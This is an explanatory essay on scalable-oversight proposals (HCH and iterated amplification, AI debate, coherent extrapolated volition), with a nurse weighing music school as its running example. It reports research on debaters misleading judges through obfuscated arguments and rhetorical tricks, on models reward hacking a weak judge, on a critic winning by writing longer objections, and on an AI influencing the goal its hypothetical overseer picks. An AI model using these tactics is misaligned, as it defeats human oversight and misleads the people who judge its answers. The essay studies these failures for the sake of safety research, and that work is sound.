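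1. The person receives a question and asks a subquestion, which X answers. They repeat this a fixed number of times, and then the person gives a final answer. The developers record every step.
2. The developers train another model, H′, to predict the person's part in these records: which subquestions to ask and what to conclude.
3. H′ takes the person's place and answers many more questions with X's help, which saves the person's time.
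4. The developers train X to give these answers directly, without any subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so the person can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. X learns to copy those answers, which makes it a rough depth-0 system. The person can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle. X learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats, adding about one level of the tree each time. At each stage, X trains on answers slightly better than its own. If all goes well, X eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

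The finished model can reason differently from the team. Christiano and colleagues expect it to find its own methods, which may treat a problem as a whole, and they count this as an advantage because working in pieces is often inefficient. Conclusions about how the tree reasons therefore don't automatically apply to the model. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) assesses iterated amplification and its rivals separately for outer alignment (roughly, whether the training target is right) and inner alignment (roughly, whether the trained model pursues that target). Even a perfect defence of HCH would address only outer alignment.

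### Experiments on splitting up the work

All of this assumes that people can divide hard thinking into small pieces and combine the results, an idea researchers call factored cognition.

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find where it ends up after 12 shuffles, one can ask where it is after 6, and then where an item in that position ends up after another 6. The other problems included finding the shortest path through a network and adding up the values of a function over many inputs.

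The loop worked on all five problems. X learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though it used about twice as much computation per question. The model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples, while iterated amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the problem. Accuracy fell slightly with each level, because a correct answer at one depth requires several correct answers at the depth below.

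But in these experiments a short program took the person's place, splitting up the problems with methods the researchers already knew would work. The researchers say the experiments therefore shed no light on whether people can split up interesting real problems. The experiments do show that training can be stable even though the model learns from a target it helped produce.

Ought (2020) ran the film-review test with human participants. An expert read a whole review by the critic Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if the judges accepted every step. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true.

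Judges who saw only a bare claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the method accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 true ones. It was right about 69% of the time, compared with 65% with one layer. These figures overstate its accuracy because Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the data, and did so separately for each depth. Under other reasonable rules, two-layer accuracy fell to 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and the results don't establish that two layers are better than one.

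The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", and a judge who saw only those words could easily agree. Anyone who had read the review would know that the critic was being rude about adults, since one of the characters had graduated from college. But the evidence for this was scattered through the review, so the opposing expert couldn't fit it into a short quotation. Judges also failed to notice when a piece of evidence was missing.

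A year later, OpenAI tried a much larger task, summarizing whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, a language model that could take in only about 1,500 words at once, to do this in steps. A fixed program cut each book into chunks. The model summarized the chunks, then summarized batches of those summaries, and continued until there was one summary of the book. People trained it by writing summaries and choosing between pairs of them. They didn't need to read the book, because they only had to judge each summary against the passage or shorter summaries it was based on. Collecting the same kind of data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

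The researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings for any single step, as one would expect if errors build up from one step to the next.

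Some of the errors came from splitting the text. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through dozens of small details. Each detail is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the book's main theme never reaches the final summary. Later language models can read a whole novel at once, so the quality of these summaries is now mostly of historical interest, but a tree of people who each have one day would still face this problem.

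The nurse's question could easily have the same structure. Perhaps she really wants to get away from night shifts, and music is just the most attractive way to do it. The signs might be a remark about sleep in her budget, a gap in her practice diary and a transfer request from two years ago. The copy who works on her budget has no reason to mention the remark about sleep. The top Hugh gets three sensible answers and never learns that he should have asked a different question.

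### Yudkowsky's objection

In an exchange that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published in 2018, Yudkowsky argued that this is a problem for safety as well as for ability. He started from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters, and the room as a whole gives fluent replies. Searle used it to argue that following such rules isn't understanding, but Yudkowsky's point was that the man's own values have no influence on the replies. If a reply is a dinner order, for example, the man's taste in food doesn't affect it.

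Yudkowsky thought that HCH might turn out to be a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" of this kind. A bright person who knows only arithmetic can get as far as algebra by the end of the day. It is hard to see how a system of that person's copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that depends on advanced calculus and has no obvious everyday metaphor. Perhaps they could do it by carrying out the steps of a program much smarter than they are. Ought's taxonomy points out that a tree with pointers can in principle run any computation, with each person responsible for a single step. But then no copy would understand what the program is doing or be able to tell whether it is doing good or harm, so even if Hugh is kind and sensible, his kindness would not affect what the program does.

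Christiano agreed with part of this. He said he had never argued that a system is safe because its parts are, and he accepted that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search for solutions without realizing it. But he thought systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimization. He planned to start with weak agents that do none of this optimization, combine them in ways that add ability but not dangerous optimization, and repeat. Whether that is possible depends on how far people can split up thinking. To settle the matter, he proposed finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and running the experiment.

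They also differed over how far a person's thinking can go without outside correction. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, improved by training on the results of its own searches, a loop much like iterated amplification. But AlphaGo also had an outside measure of success, because the rules of Go determine who wins. A tree of Hughs has no such measure and depends on Hugh's own sense of what a good answer looks like, so Yudkowsky argued that it can work only if Hugh would become very wise given unlimited time. Christiano accepted this condition, and thought that people, even with only a short time each, would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions we face.

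Yudkowsky was more hopeful about a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he said could do nice things. But as he understood the plan, each simulated person could work for only a day because training needs so many examples. He also liked the idea of exact imitation, since an exact imitation of a decent person would be just as decent. But he thought that a system able to imitate someone that well would already have to be dangerously powerful, and that a cruder imitation might lose the decency. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. He planned to have a more capable system inspect the reasoning of each weaker one, which he considered a hard problem in itself.

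Ought suggests that a copy could call up a record of the entire tree and have other copies look for problems that no copy could see from its own part of the tree. But those copies would still have to study a record of a billion days' work in small pieces. Ought suspects that a tree may already need to be good at this kind of reasoning before the record can help.

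## Building the advisor from two debaters and a human judge

In debate, an opponent gains by finding mistakes in an answer, whereas in HCH no copy of Hugh gains anything by finding another copy's mistakes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems, which they call Alice and Bob, to argue in front of a person who decides which of them has won. The two systems may also know things that Hugh doesn't, such as the state of a music school's accounts.

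### The game, move by move

Suppose the nurse is the judge and the debate is about her own question. The game has five steps:

1. Alice and Bob both see the question: should she leave her job for four years of musical training?
2. Each of them gives an answer. Alice answers that she should go, and Bob that she should stay.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The nurse reads the exchange and picks a winner. Her instructions might be to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing".
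5. One system's gain is the other's loss, and training makes both of them better at winning.

Bob might start by pointing out that the school will run out of money within a year, which would persuade the nurse to stay. Alice might reply that a university has agreed to take over the school and its students, which would persuade the nurse to go. If Bob can show that the agreement covers only students in their final year, he wins. The debate ends when one of the systems predicts that another statement won't change the nurse's mind and concedes. Her feeling sure isn't enough to end it, since by then she has already felt sure twice.

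Nobody assigns sides, so Alice and Bob can give the same answer. But neither may abandon a position once they have taken it. If Alice responds to the news about the school's finances by recommending a different school, she loses, because Bob's point was enough to defeat her first answer. A debater also needs to refute only one of the opponent's points. These rules keep the debate to a single line of argument.

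The nurse wouldn't normally see any of this. Developers need the debates for training, and afterwards the system can simply give its opening answer.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep every later statement consistent with the lie, while the opponent only has to find one inconsistency. If the claim is true, honesty is the best strategy for both systems, and neither can do better by lying while the other stays honest.

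Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question. They tried the game informally with a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge couldn't see. The honest player might say that a spot is the cat's green eye. If the liar replies that it is a blade of grass, there should be more green above or below it. Each player could reveal one pixel, which was enough to settle a dispute about colour. They found that lying was extremely difficult as long as the players knew how to play.

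### Ten billion end points and one path

Suppose Alice supports her answer with ten points, supports each of those with ten more, and continues for ten levels. The tenth level would contain 10¹⁰, or ten billion, points. The nurse would need about 317 years to check them at one per second.

In a debate, Bob picks whichever of the first ten points he thinks is false. Alice gives her ten reasons for that point, Bob picks again, and after ten choices they reach a single end point, which the nurse checks. By then she has read a hundred statements. If an end point is false and Bob knows which one, he can lead her to it. If he leads her to a true one, that is some evidence that all the others are true, because a strong opponent would have picked the weakest one he could find.

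Irving and colleagues make this precise by replacing the nurse with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time. This means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as *n*² or *n*³. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob makes one reply *y*, Alice can win the debate about question *q* exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

In words, there is something Alice can say such that H accepts her answer whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more alternations of "there is" and "whatever". If the number of turns can grow polynomially too, then optimal play settles any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, with no limit on time. In theory, a tree of subquestions like HCH reaches the same class.

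For example, Alice might claim to know how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. She gives the total and says how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about one of the halves, and Bob says which. She splits that half in two, and they continue until only one number is left. H then tests whether it is prime. This takes about a hundred rounds, while counting the primes directly would mean testing about 10³⁰ numbers.

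The result assumes that Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power and that we can choose a judge to suit the problem, but here the judge has to be the nurse. Irving and colleagues use the result only as an analogy, to show that a weak judge needn't limit what a debate can settle.

### What the judge needs to hear

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI systems. Debate is an unusual advisor because it leaves the nurse as she is and idealizes the case that Alice and Bob put to her, whereas Railton gives the person complete information and removes her errors. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) presents debate as an attempt to approximate what a person would say if she had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time, and someone to point out her biases.

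Debate could help when the human in HCH fails to ask the right question. If the nurse mainly wants to get away from night shifts, the Hugh at the top of the tree may never think to ask about them. In a debate, Bob can answer that she should stay and request day shifts, and Alice loses unless she has a reply. Irving and colleagues count this as an advantage over amplification, since debate can work even when no human could find the right subquestion.

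But a fact counts in a debate only if one of the systems gains by raising it. Railton's "all relevant facts" therefore becomes "all facts that would change the judgment if contested". A simple argument for treating the two as equivalent is that the losing side would mention any fact that would overturn the verdict. So if the losing side has nothing to add, no such fact exists, and the nurse has heard only a few facts but reached the same verdict she would have reached with full information.

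The argument fails if neither system knows the fact, or if the nurse can't verify it. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. If Bob claims that the school is nearly bankrupt, Alice denies it, and nobody can open the accounts, the nurse is no better off than before.

Some facts matter only in combination. Suppose the nurse prefers the musician's life by fifteen points, and that life has twenty small drawbacks worth one point each. The drawbacks would change her mind together but not individually. Bob can state the total and let Alice challenge any item on the list, which works when considerations add up. Irving and colleagues aren't sure it works in general. An irregular income, for instance, may matter far more to someone who is also in debt.

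The largest difference is that "would change the judgment" depends on how this particular judge reacts. She may dismiss a fact that should worry her, and she may respond to things that aren't facts. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding rhetorical tricks to one side of debates about detective stories shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

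So the two standards agree only if the systems know enough, the nurse can check what they tell her, and she gives each fact the weight she would give it if she knew everything. Even then, the standards agree only about the verdict, because the nurse has still heard only a few facts by the end of the debate. Agreement about the verdict is enough for a training target, but Railton's formula is about what a fully informed person would want, and the debate can at best predict that.

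### When nobody can find the flaw

Bob can lead the nurse to a false end point only if he knows where it is. Barnes and Christiano described what happens when he doesn't in *Debate update* (2020). They had run debates about physics problems with human debaters and judges, fixing the rules as they found weaknesses. For instance, when dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, the researchers let the opponent question a teammate of the speaker who hadn't seen how the debate continued. But they found no fix for what they call obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal error that neither side can locate.

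The simplest example, which they give in a slightly different form, involves a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime, but they don't reveal what divides it, and nobody knows a fast way to find out. Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims for each range that it contains no divisor. Bob has run the test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but neither he nor Alice can tell which. If he guesses, she splits that range into ten smaller ones and he has to guess again. After ten guesses, he has about one chance in ten billion of having picked the right range every time, and he needs about 300 more guesses to narrow the range to a single number.

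Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of its type. They worried more about the physics debates, where a dishonest debater can repeatedly choose a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Eventually the false answer rests on many plausible claims, and nobody knows which of them are false. Honest arguments were also long, and an error at any step could ruin them. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favour the honest side.

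Something similar could happen to the nurse. Suppose Bob has learned from thousands of musicians' careers that she probably won't earn a living from music. Alice adds up forty small estimates of what the nurse could earn from weddings, private pupils and so on, and argues that she will. Bob can only reply that some of the estimates must be too high. If he built a sound case from forty estimates, Alice could make the same reply. Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justifiably confident of things they couldn't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, because their confidence comes from experience. So Bob may know the fact that ought to change the nurse's mind and still be unable to win the debate with it.

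### What the later protocols prove

This problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE result, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the divisor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Roughly, one system writes out its reasoning, the other points to a step, and a person judges that step. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is, so if the systems were drafting a contract, a person would have to look at only a fixed number of sentences. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for similar problems that need only one system and no opponent.

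The proof assumes that the systems can write out the whole argument in steps that people could check, given enough time. Alice would have to produce all ten billion end points. The assumption also excludes what Bob learned from those thousands of careers, unless he can write it out in such steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to the branching argument and changes Bob's task. Alice still breaks her claim into parts, but Bob now gives each part a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that part. She gains only if she is right about the direction, and how much she gains depends on how far off he was. A person judges only the last step.

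In the example of the large number, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob will be off by only 10 percentage points. One level further down, he will be off by about one percentage point. Bob also said at the start that the number is almost certainly not prime, so Alice earns almost nothing for claiming that it is.

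The 2025 paper proves two things about this game:

- An honest Alice can win against any Bob, if she can break her argument into parts that she is able to answer and the argument is stable.
- An honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from profiting on average, whether or not her argument is stable, and he needs computing power comparable to hers.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. It is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If Alice's conclusion depends on all forty of her estimates being right, ρ is 40. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with the wrong kind of probability,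 which made its main theorem false. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

If every good argument for music school is a long chain of steps that must all be correct, Alice may lose even though she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a sound argument of that kind from an obfuscated one. The protocol would give the nurse a cautious advisor, which recommends a change only when several independent reasons support it. The advisor could also need a lot of computing power, because the bound on Bob's computing power contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of parts at each level. The factor is 64 with two parts and about a billion with ten.

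### Debates with real judges

To test whether debate helps a judge, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. Several early studies arranged this by letting the debaters read a text that the judge couldn't see. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debate helped weaker models judge stronger ones under these conditions. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, judges who saw a debate didn't consistently do better than judges who answered alone.

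*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) relied on the debaters being more capable than the judges, and hid no information from the judges. The researchers recruited 507 people who weren't experts in the topics, which were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single "consultant", and then chose again. The consultant argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Weaker AI models also judged the debates.

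| Judge | Correct before | Correct after | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, after a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| Groups of people, votes weighted by confidence, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, after a debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

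Debate improved people's accuracy, but the consultant did not. People who read a debate started below the 50% expected from guessing and finished less than eight points above it. On questions about a related fact rather than the debated one, accuracy was 58.4%, which could have been due to chance. Voting helped, but discussing the debate with other judges added nothing. The larger models usually had the right answer before the debate, so they had less room to improve. The small Gemma model had more room to improve but did much worse after the debate.

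*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for people who judged claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, and consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. But language models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged more accurately than the people did, at 78.5% against 70.1%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason for such mixed results. It used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, another criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge,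 and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

Elasky and colleagues also found that a single criticism provided nearly all the benefit and that further replies made no measurable difference. In the complexity result, debate's power comes from many rounds, so the experiment gives that result little support.

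These experiments used debate to help a judge, but the original proposal was to train on the judge's verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. They knew the correct answers but kept them out of this training. When the model trained without a critic, the judge's scores for its solutions kept rising while the solutions got worse, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when it trained on the correct answers.

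This worked only with a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then limited the critic to 150 words, which they acknowledge can stop it from explaining things that would help the judge. That is a serious limitation in an advisor that we trust because the losing side would have mentioned anything important.

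### Questions without an answer key

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Parts of the nurse's question can also be checked, such as whether the school is solvent and how many of its graduates make a living from music. But there is no answer key for whether a one-in-five chance of a career is worth four years and her savings, so nobody can measure how often judges get such a question right.

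*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did use subjective questions, and it acknowledges that judge accuracy can't be computed for them. It found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured, but this doesn't tell us whether anyone ended up with a better view. Irving and colleagues suggested measuring whether a judge's opinion settles as the debate goes on, and whether longer debates reduce known psychological biases. The second would be better evidence, since a judge can also settle on a bad answer.

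The complexity result doesn't help here, because it takes the judge's responses at the end points as given. If the nurse cares too much about what her parents will think, the verdict will reflect this even with the best possible debaters, unless one of them can talk her out of it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests, only as an intuition, that there may be a threshold. Judges who are willing to correct a bias once someone points it out would get better answers from debate, while judges who enjoy hearing their biases confirmed would get worse ones.

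It also expects some disagreements about values to survive any amount of reflection. In those cases, it recommends that an AI system look for an action that is reasonable under either view, or leave the decision to further human deliberation. When a decision might be catastrophic, it recommends doing nothing as a fallback that is usually safe. For the nurse, doing nothing means staying at the hospital, the answer Bob defended.

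## Building the advisor by extrapolating what a person would want

HCH and debate carry a person's values into the verdict more or less unchanged, including the nurse's worry about what her parents will think. Coherent extrapolated volition also takes into account how her wants would develop. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces the idea with a simpler case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would choose after certain changes, the simplest of which is telling him where the diamond is.

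### What each clause does to the nurse

Yudkowsky described four changes. He later restated the proposal, with some differences, in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains technical ideas.

The first change is to suppose that we "knew more". In the later version, the extrapolated person has all the information the AI system has, which may be less than the complete information Railton gives his advisor. The extrapolated nurse knows that the music school is about to close only if the system has the school's accounts. Otherwise, she is as unaware of the closure as Hugh is.

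"Thought faster" gives the nurse more time to think, and Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include greater intelligence. In his example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought he would see that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. With more thought, the nurse might realise that she could study part-time and keep half her shifts.

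The clause "were more the people we wished we were" changes her character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. Suppose the nurse envies a sister who plays in an orchestra, and wishes she felt no envy. If losing the envy would also end her interest in music, her volition is to stay at the hospital, but if she would still want to play, it is to leave.

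The later version replaces this clause with perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of someone who thinks he wants to outlaw green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear them, and he would change his mind. Self-control is harder to specify, because someone has to say which parts of a person should control the others. In the nurse's case, they would have to choose between the part of her that worries about her pension and the part that is happiest on stage.

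The last condition is that we "had grown up farther together". The system would model how people influence one another, because Yudkowsky didn't want to extrapolate the person the nurse would become if she made all her decisions alone in a padded cell. He also hoped that these influences make people kinder. In the extrapolation, the nurse would spend years among musicians, patients and relatives whose own views were changing too. The short definition in the Arbital article omits this condition, so it is less clear there how much other people shape the result.

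The nurse also influences how the system extrapolates her. Before counting a desire, the system checks whether she would want it counted, so she could exclude her envy. The order of such questions matters. The system can first work out what she would mean by "wiser" if she knew more and thought faster, and then consult the version of her who fits that definition. It can't start by consulting a wiser nurse, because identifying her already requires some meaning for "wiser".

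Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how an extrapolation is going. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. The nurse would accept the news about the school's accounts at once, but it might take months to persuade her about the envy. Spread is unpredictability, as when her choice would depend on which teacher she met. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would complain whether she went or stayed.

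He thought that people helping their friends should extrapolate only a short distance from what those friends currently want, because people extrapolate badly and like to meddle. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's decision. But he thought AI systems should follow a different rule, since a genie that warned Fred his wish was deadly and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murder weapon.

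### Running the model again with better beliefs

In his comment about the glass of bleach, Yudkowsky also sketched how a system might do this. With some notation added, the steps are:

1. The system observes the nurse and builds a model that predicts her decisions, including her mistakes.
2. It separates the model into her aims, V, and her beliefs, B, so that D(V, B) is the choice it expects her to make.
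3. It replaces B with its own, better-informed beliefs, B*.
4. It runs the model again. D(V, B*) is its estimate of what she would choose if she knew what it knows.

If she is thirsty and thinks the bleach is water, D(V, B) is to drink it, while D(V, B*) is to find some water instead.

The second step is the hard one because a model can predict someone's choices very well without containing separate parts for aims and beliefs, and the choices alone may not be enough to tell the two apart. Suppose the nurse turns down an audition. She may not want to perform, or she may want to but expect to fail. Either would explain the refusal, but they lead to opposite predictions once the system adds to her beliefs the fact that she plays well.

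She may also have no consistent aims to extract. The Arbital article imagines someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If *u* measures how much he wants each topping, then

*u*(onions) > *u*(pineapple) > *u*(mushrooms) > *u*(onions)

which is impossible. Experimenters can produce such circles by choosing three options so that each pair draws attention to a different quality. The nurse might prefer music school to the hospital because it is more exciting, the hospital to a teaching job because it pays better, and the teaching job to music school because it leaves her evenings free. People also judge outcomes by comparison with what they already have, and a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. She may therefore answer differently depending on whether someone describes the move as gaining a career or losing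 a salary.

The article suggests we could still help the pizza eater by offering him all three toppings at once, serving the one he would enjoy most, letting him pick his own, or working out what he would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. But these methods can lead to different pizzas, so whoever chooses the method partly chooses the result. This is a problem for anyone who uses the verdict as evidence of aims the nurse already had. Yudkowsky accepted in his comment that getting consistent aims out of a messy model takes more than correcting its beliefs and running it forward.

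Because CEV extrapolates people, it has to specify the process that changes them as well as the traits they end up with. The traits alone may not determine the verdict, since two ways of making the nurse perfectly logical might lead the nurse to want different things.

Starting from a process helps because it gives researchers a factual question to answer. Yudkowsky wanted the system to approximate what would happen to a person's opinions if she had new knowledge inserted into her mind, thought for a year, or spent fifty years growing up. Researchers could test short extrapolations by predicting what someone will want after a week of study and then waiting a week. They can't test a fifty-year extrapolation this way before they have to act on it.

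### A simulated person who specifies the goal

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to define such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI system a way to work out what to pursue, instead of a list of goals. In Christiano's design, a simulated person gets vast amounts of time and computing power and specifies what the AI should pursue. She could study ethics for centuries, or design something wiser than herself and consult it. Formally, the simulation outputs a number, and the AI tries to make that number as large as possible. Christiano thought this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution.

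Paul Christiano gives the general form of this approach in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*. He defines the value U(*w*) of a possible world *w* as how good he would judge it after an idealized process of reflection. He also defines U′(*a*), his judgment of an action *a* after the same process. Judging whole worlds might require him to become a very different person, but actions are "close to home". To judge actions, the reflection only needs to be as wise as the AI, because benefits that the AI can't anticipate can't affect its choice.

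The AI would only have to reason about the simulation's likely output, not run it, just as a mathematician can prove things about a number too long to write down. Readers of the proposal worried that the AI might run the simulation anyway and use up enormous resources, or that the simulated person might not be intelligent enough to make use of the time. Another reader compared the plan to building a city on the moon to work on global warming. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked that the design doesn't depend on any particular theory of what morality is, a question the simulated person can work on herself.

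Wei Dai, another researcher who writes on these forums, objected that the AI might influence what the hypothetical person says. The AI can't send her a signal, since she exists only as part of a definition, but if she works out what it would do under various goals before choosing one, her choice depends on what kind of system it is. The AI's goal is a high number, so it would benefit from being a system whose behaviour leads her to choose a goal that is easy to achieve.

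One reply was that she should take no input from the AI and avoid simulating it, so that it has no influence over her. Christiano thought she would eventually have to take input from the AI or simulate it, once she was powerful enough, because that is how she controls it. A commenter read this as meaning that avoiding the AI is a safety rule she might relax once she knew enough to do so safely. On that reading, she could work on the objection herself, with far more time than anyone outside has, but she would have to notice the problem before she started modelling the AI.

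*An argument against indirect normativity* claims that there is another serious objection but doesn't explain it. One reply interprets the objection as involving blackmail, in which another agent controls an AI by threatening it, and argues that this would be a danger for many designs besides Christiano's.

Christiano later preferred a version with people closer to real ones. He worried that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about the earlier design's abstract definition, and that people living in its strange conditions might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours. In the later version, a person alive now hands the decision to a future self, who can hand it on again. They all live in the real world under the AI's protection, and each says only what they want their own future to look like. Ideally, none of them could tell that they were hypothetical.

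A commenter pointed out that a long chain might end in a very improbable future that the AI has had no reason to learn about. In response, Christiano proposed keeping the people in the chain very similar to those who will actually exist. He also noted that someone late in the chain may realise that an earlier step was a mistake but not want to report it, because the AI would then bring about a different future. For example, if the nurse at 45 regrets music school but met her husband there, she might say that all had gone well.

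### Whether a simulated deliberator has moral standing

If a simulation of the nurse is detailed enough to deliberate for a year, it may also be detailed enough to have experiences. Finding out what she wants would then involve creating another person, perhaps making her suffer for years, and ending her life once she had answered. Debate avoids this problem because the judge is a real person. HCH would have it if someone ran the tree with detailed simulations of Hugh, but iterated amplification does not involve running the tree.

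Yudkowsky replied that he can imagine people, at least roughly, without creating them. He also thought a population might be easier to predict than a person. A system might predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal, without simulating anyone in detail. He hoped this would be enough for "emergency first aid" to humanity. Predictions about a population wouldn't be enough for the nurse, who wants to know about herself.

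Banning conscious simulations limits how accurately the system can predict individuals, and Yudkowsky worried that it might also bias the results. For instance, it might prevent the system from working out what people would decide about which simulations count as conscious. In his later comment he still insisted on abstract models, but admitted that he had no good idea how an extrapolated volition could care about conscious experiences without having any. Christiano's later version has the same problem. He wants the hypothetical people to be unable to tell that they are hypothetical, but he expects the AI to reason about them so abstractly that it couldn't predict any of their statements in detail. Reasoning that abstractly probably wouldn't create anyone, but the AI would also learn less from the people it reasons about.

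### From one person's volition to humanity's

An advisor based on the nurse's own extrapolated volition could help her decide about music school, but CEV uses all of humanity's volition and acts only where people's wishes agree. In the Arbital article's example, nearly everyone would still want not to be killed by a runaway AI, but people might never agree on the best pizza toppings, so the system should leave that choice to them. Whether one nurse studies music is probably more like the choice of toppings, so an advisor based on CEV would only tell her to decide for herself.

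Yudkowsky suggested that agreement should depend on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A weak and muddled preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He also wanted the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.

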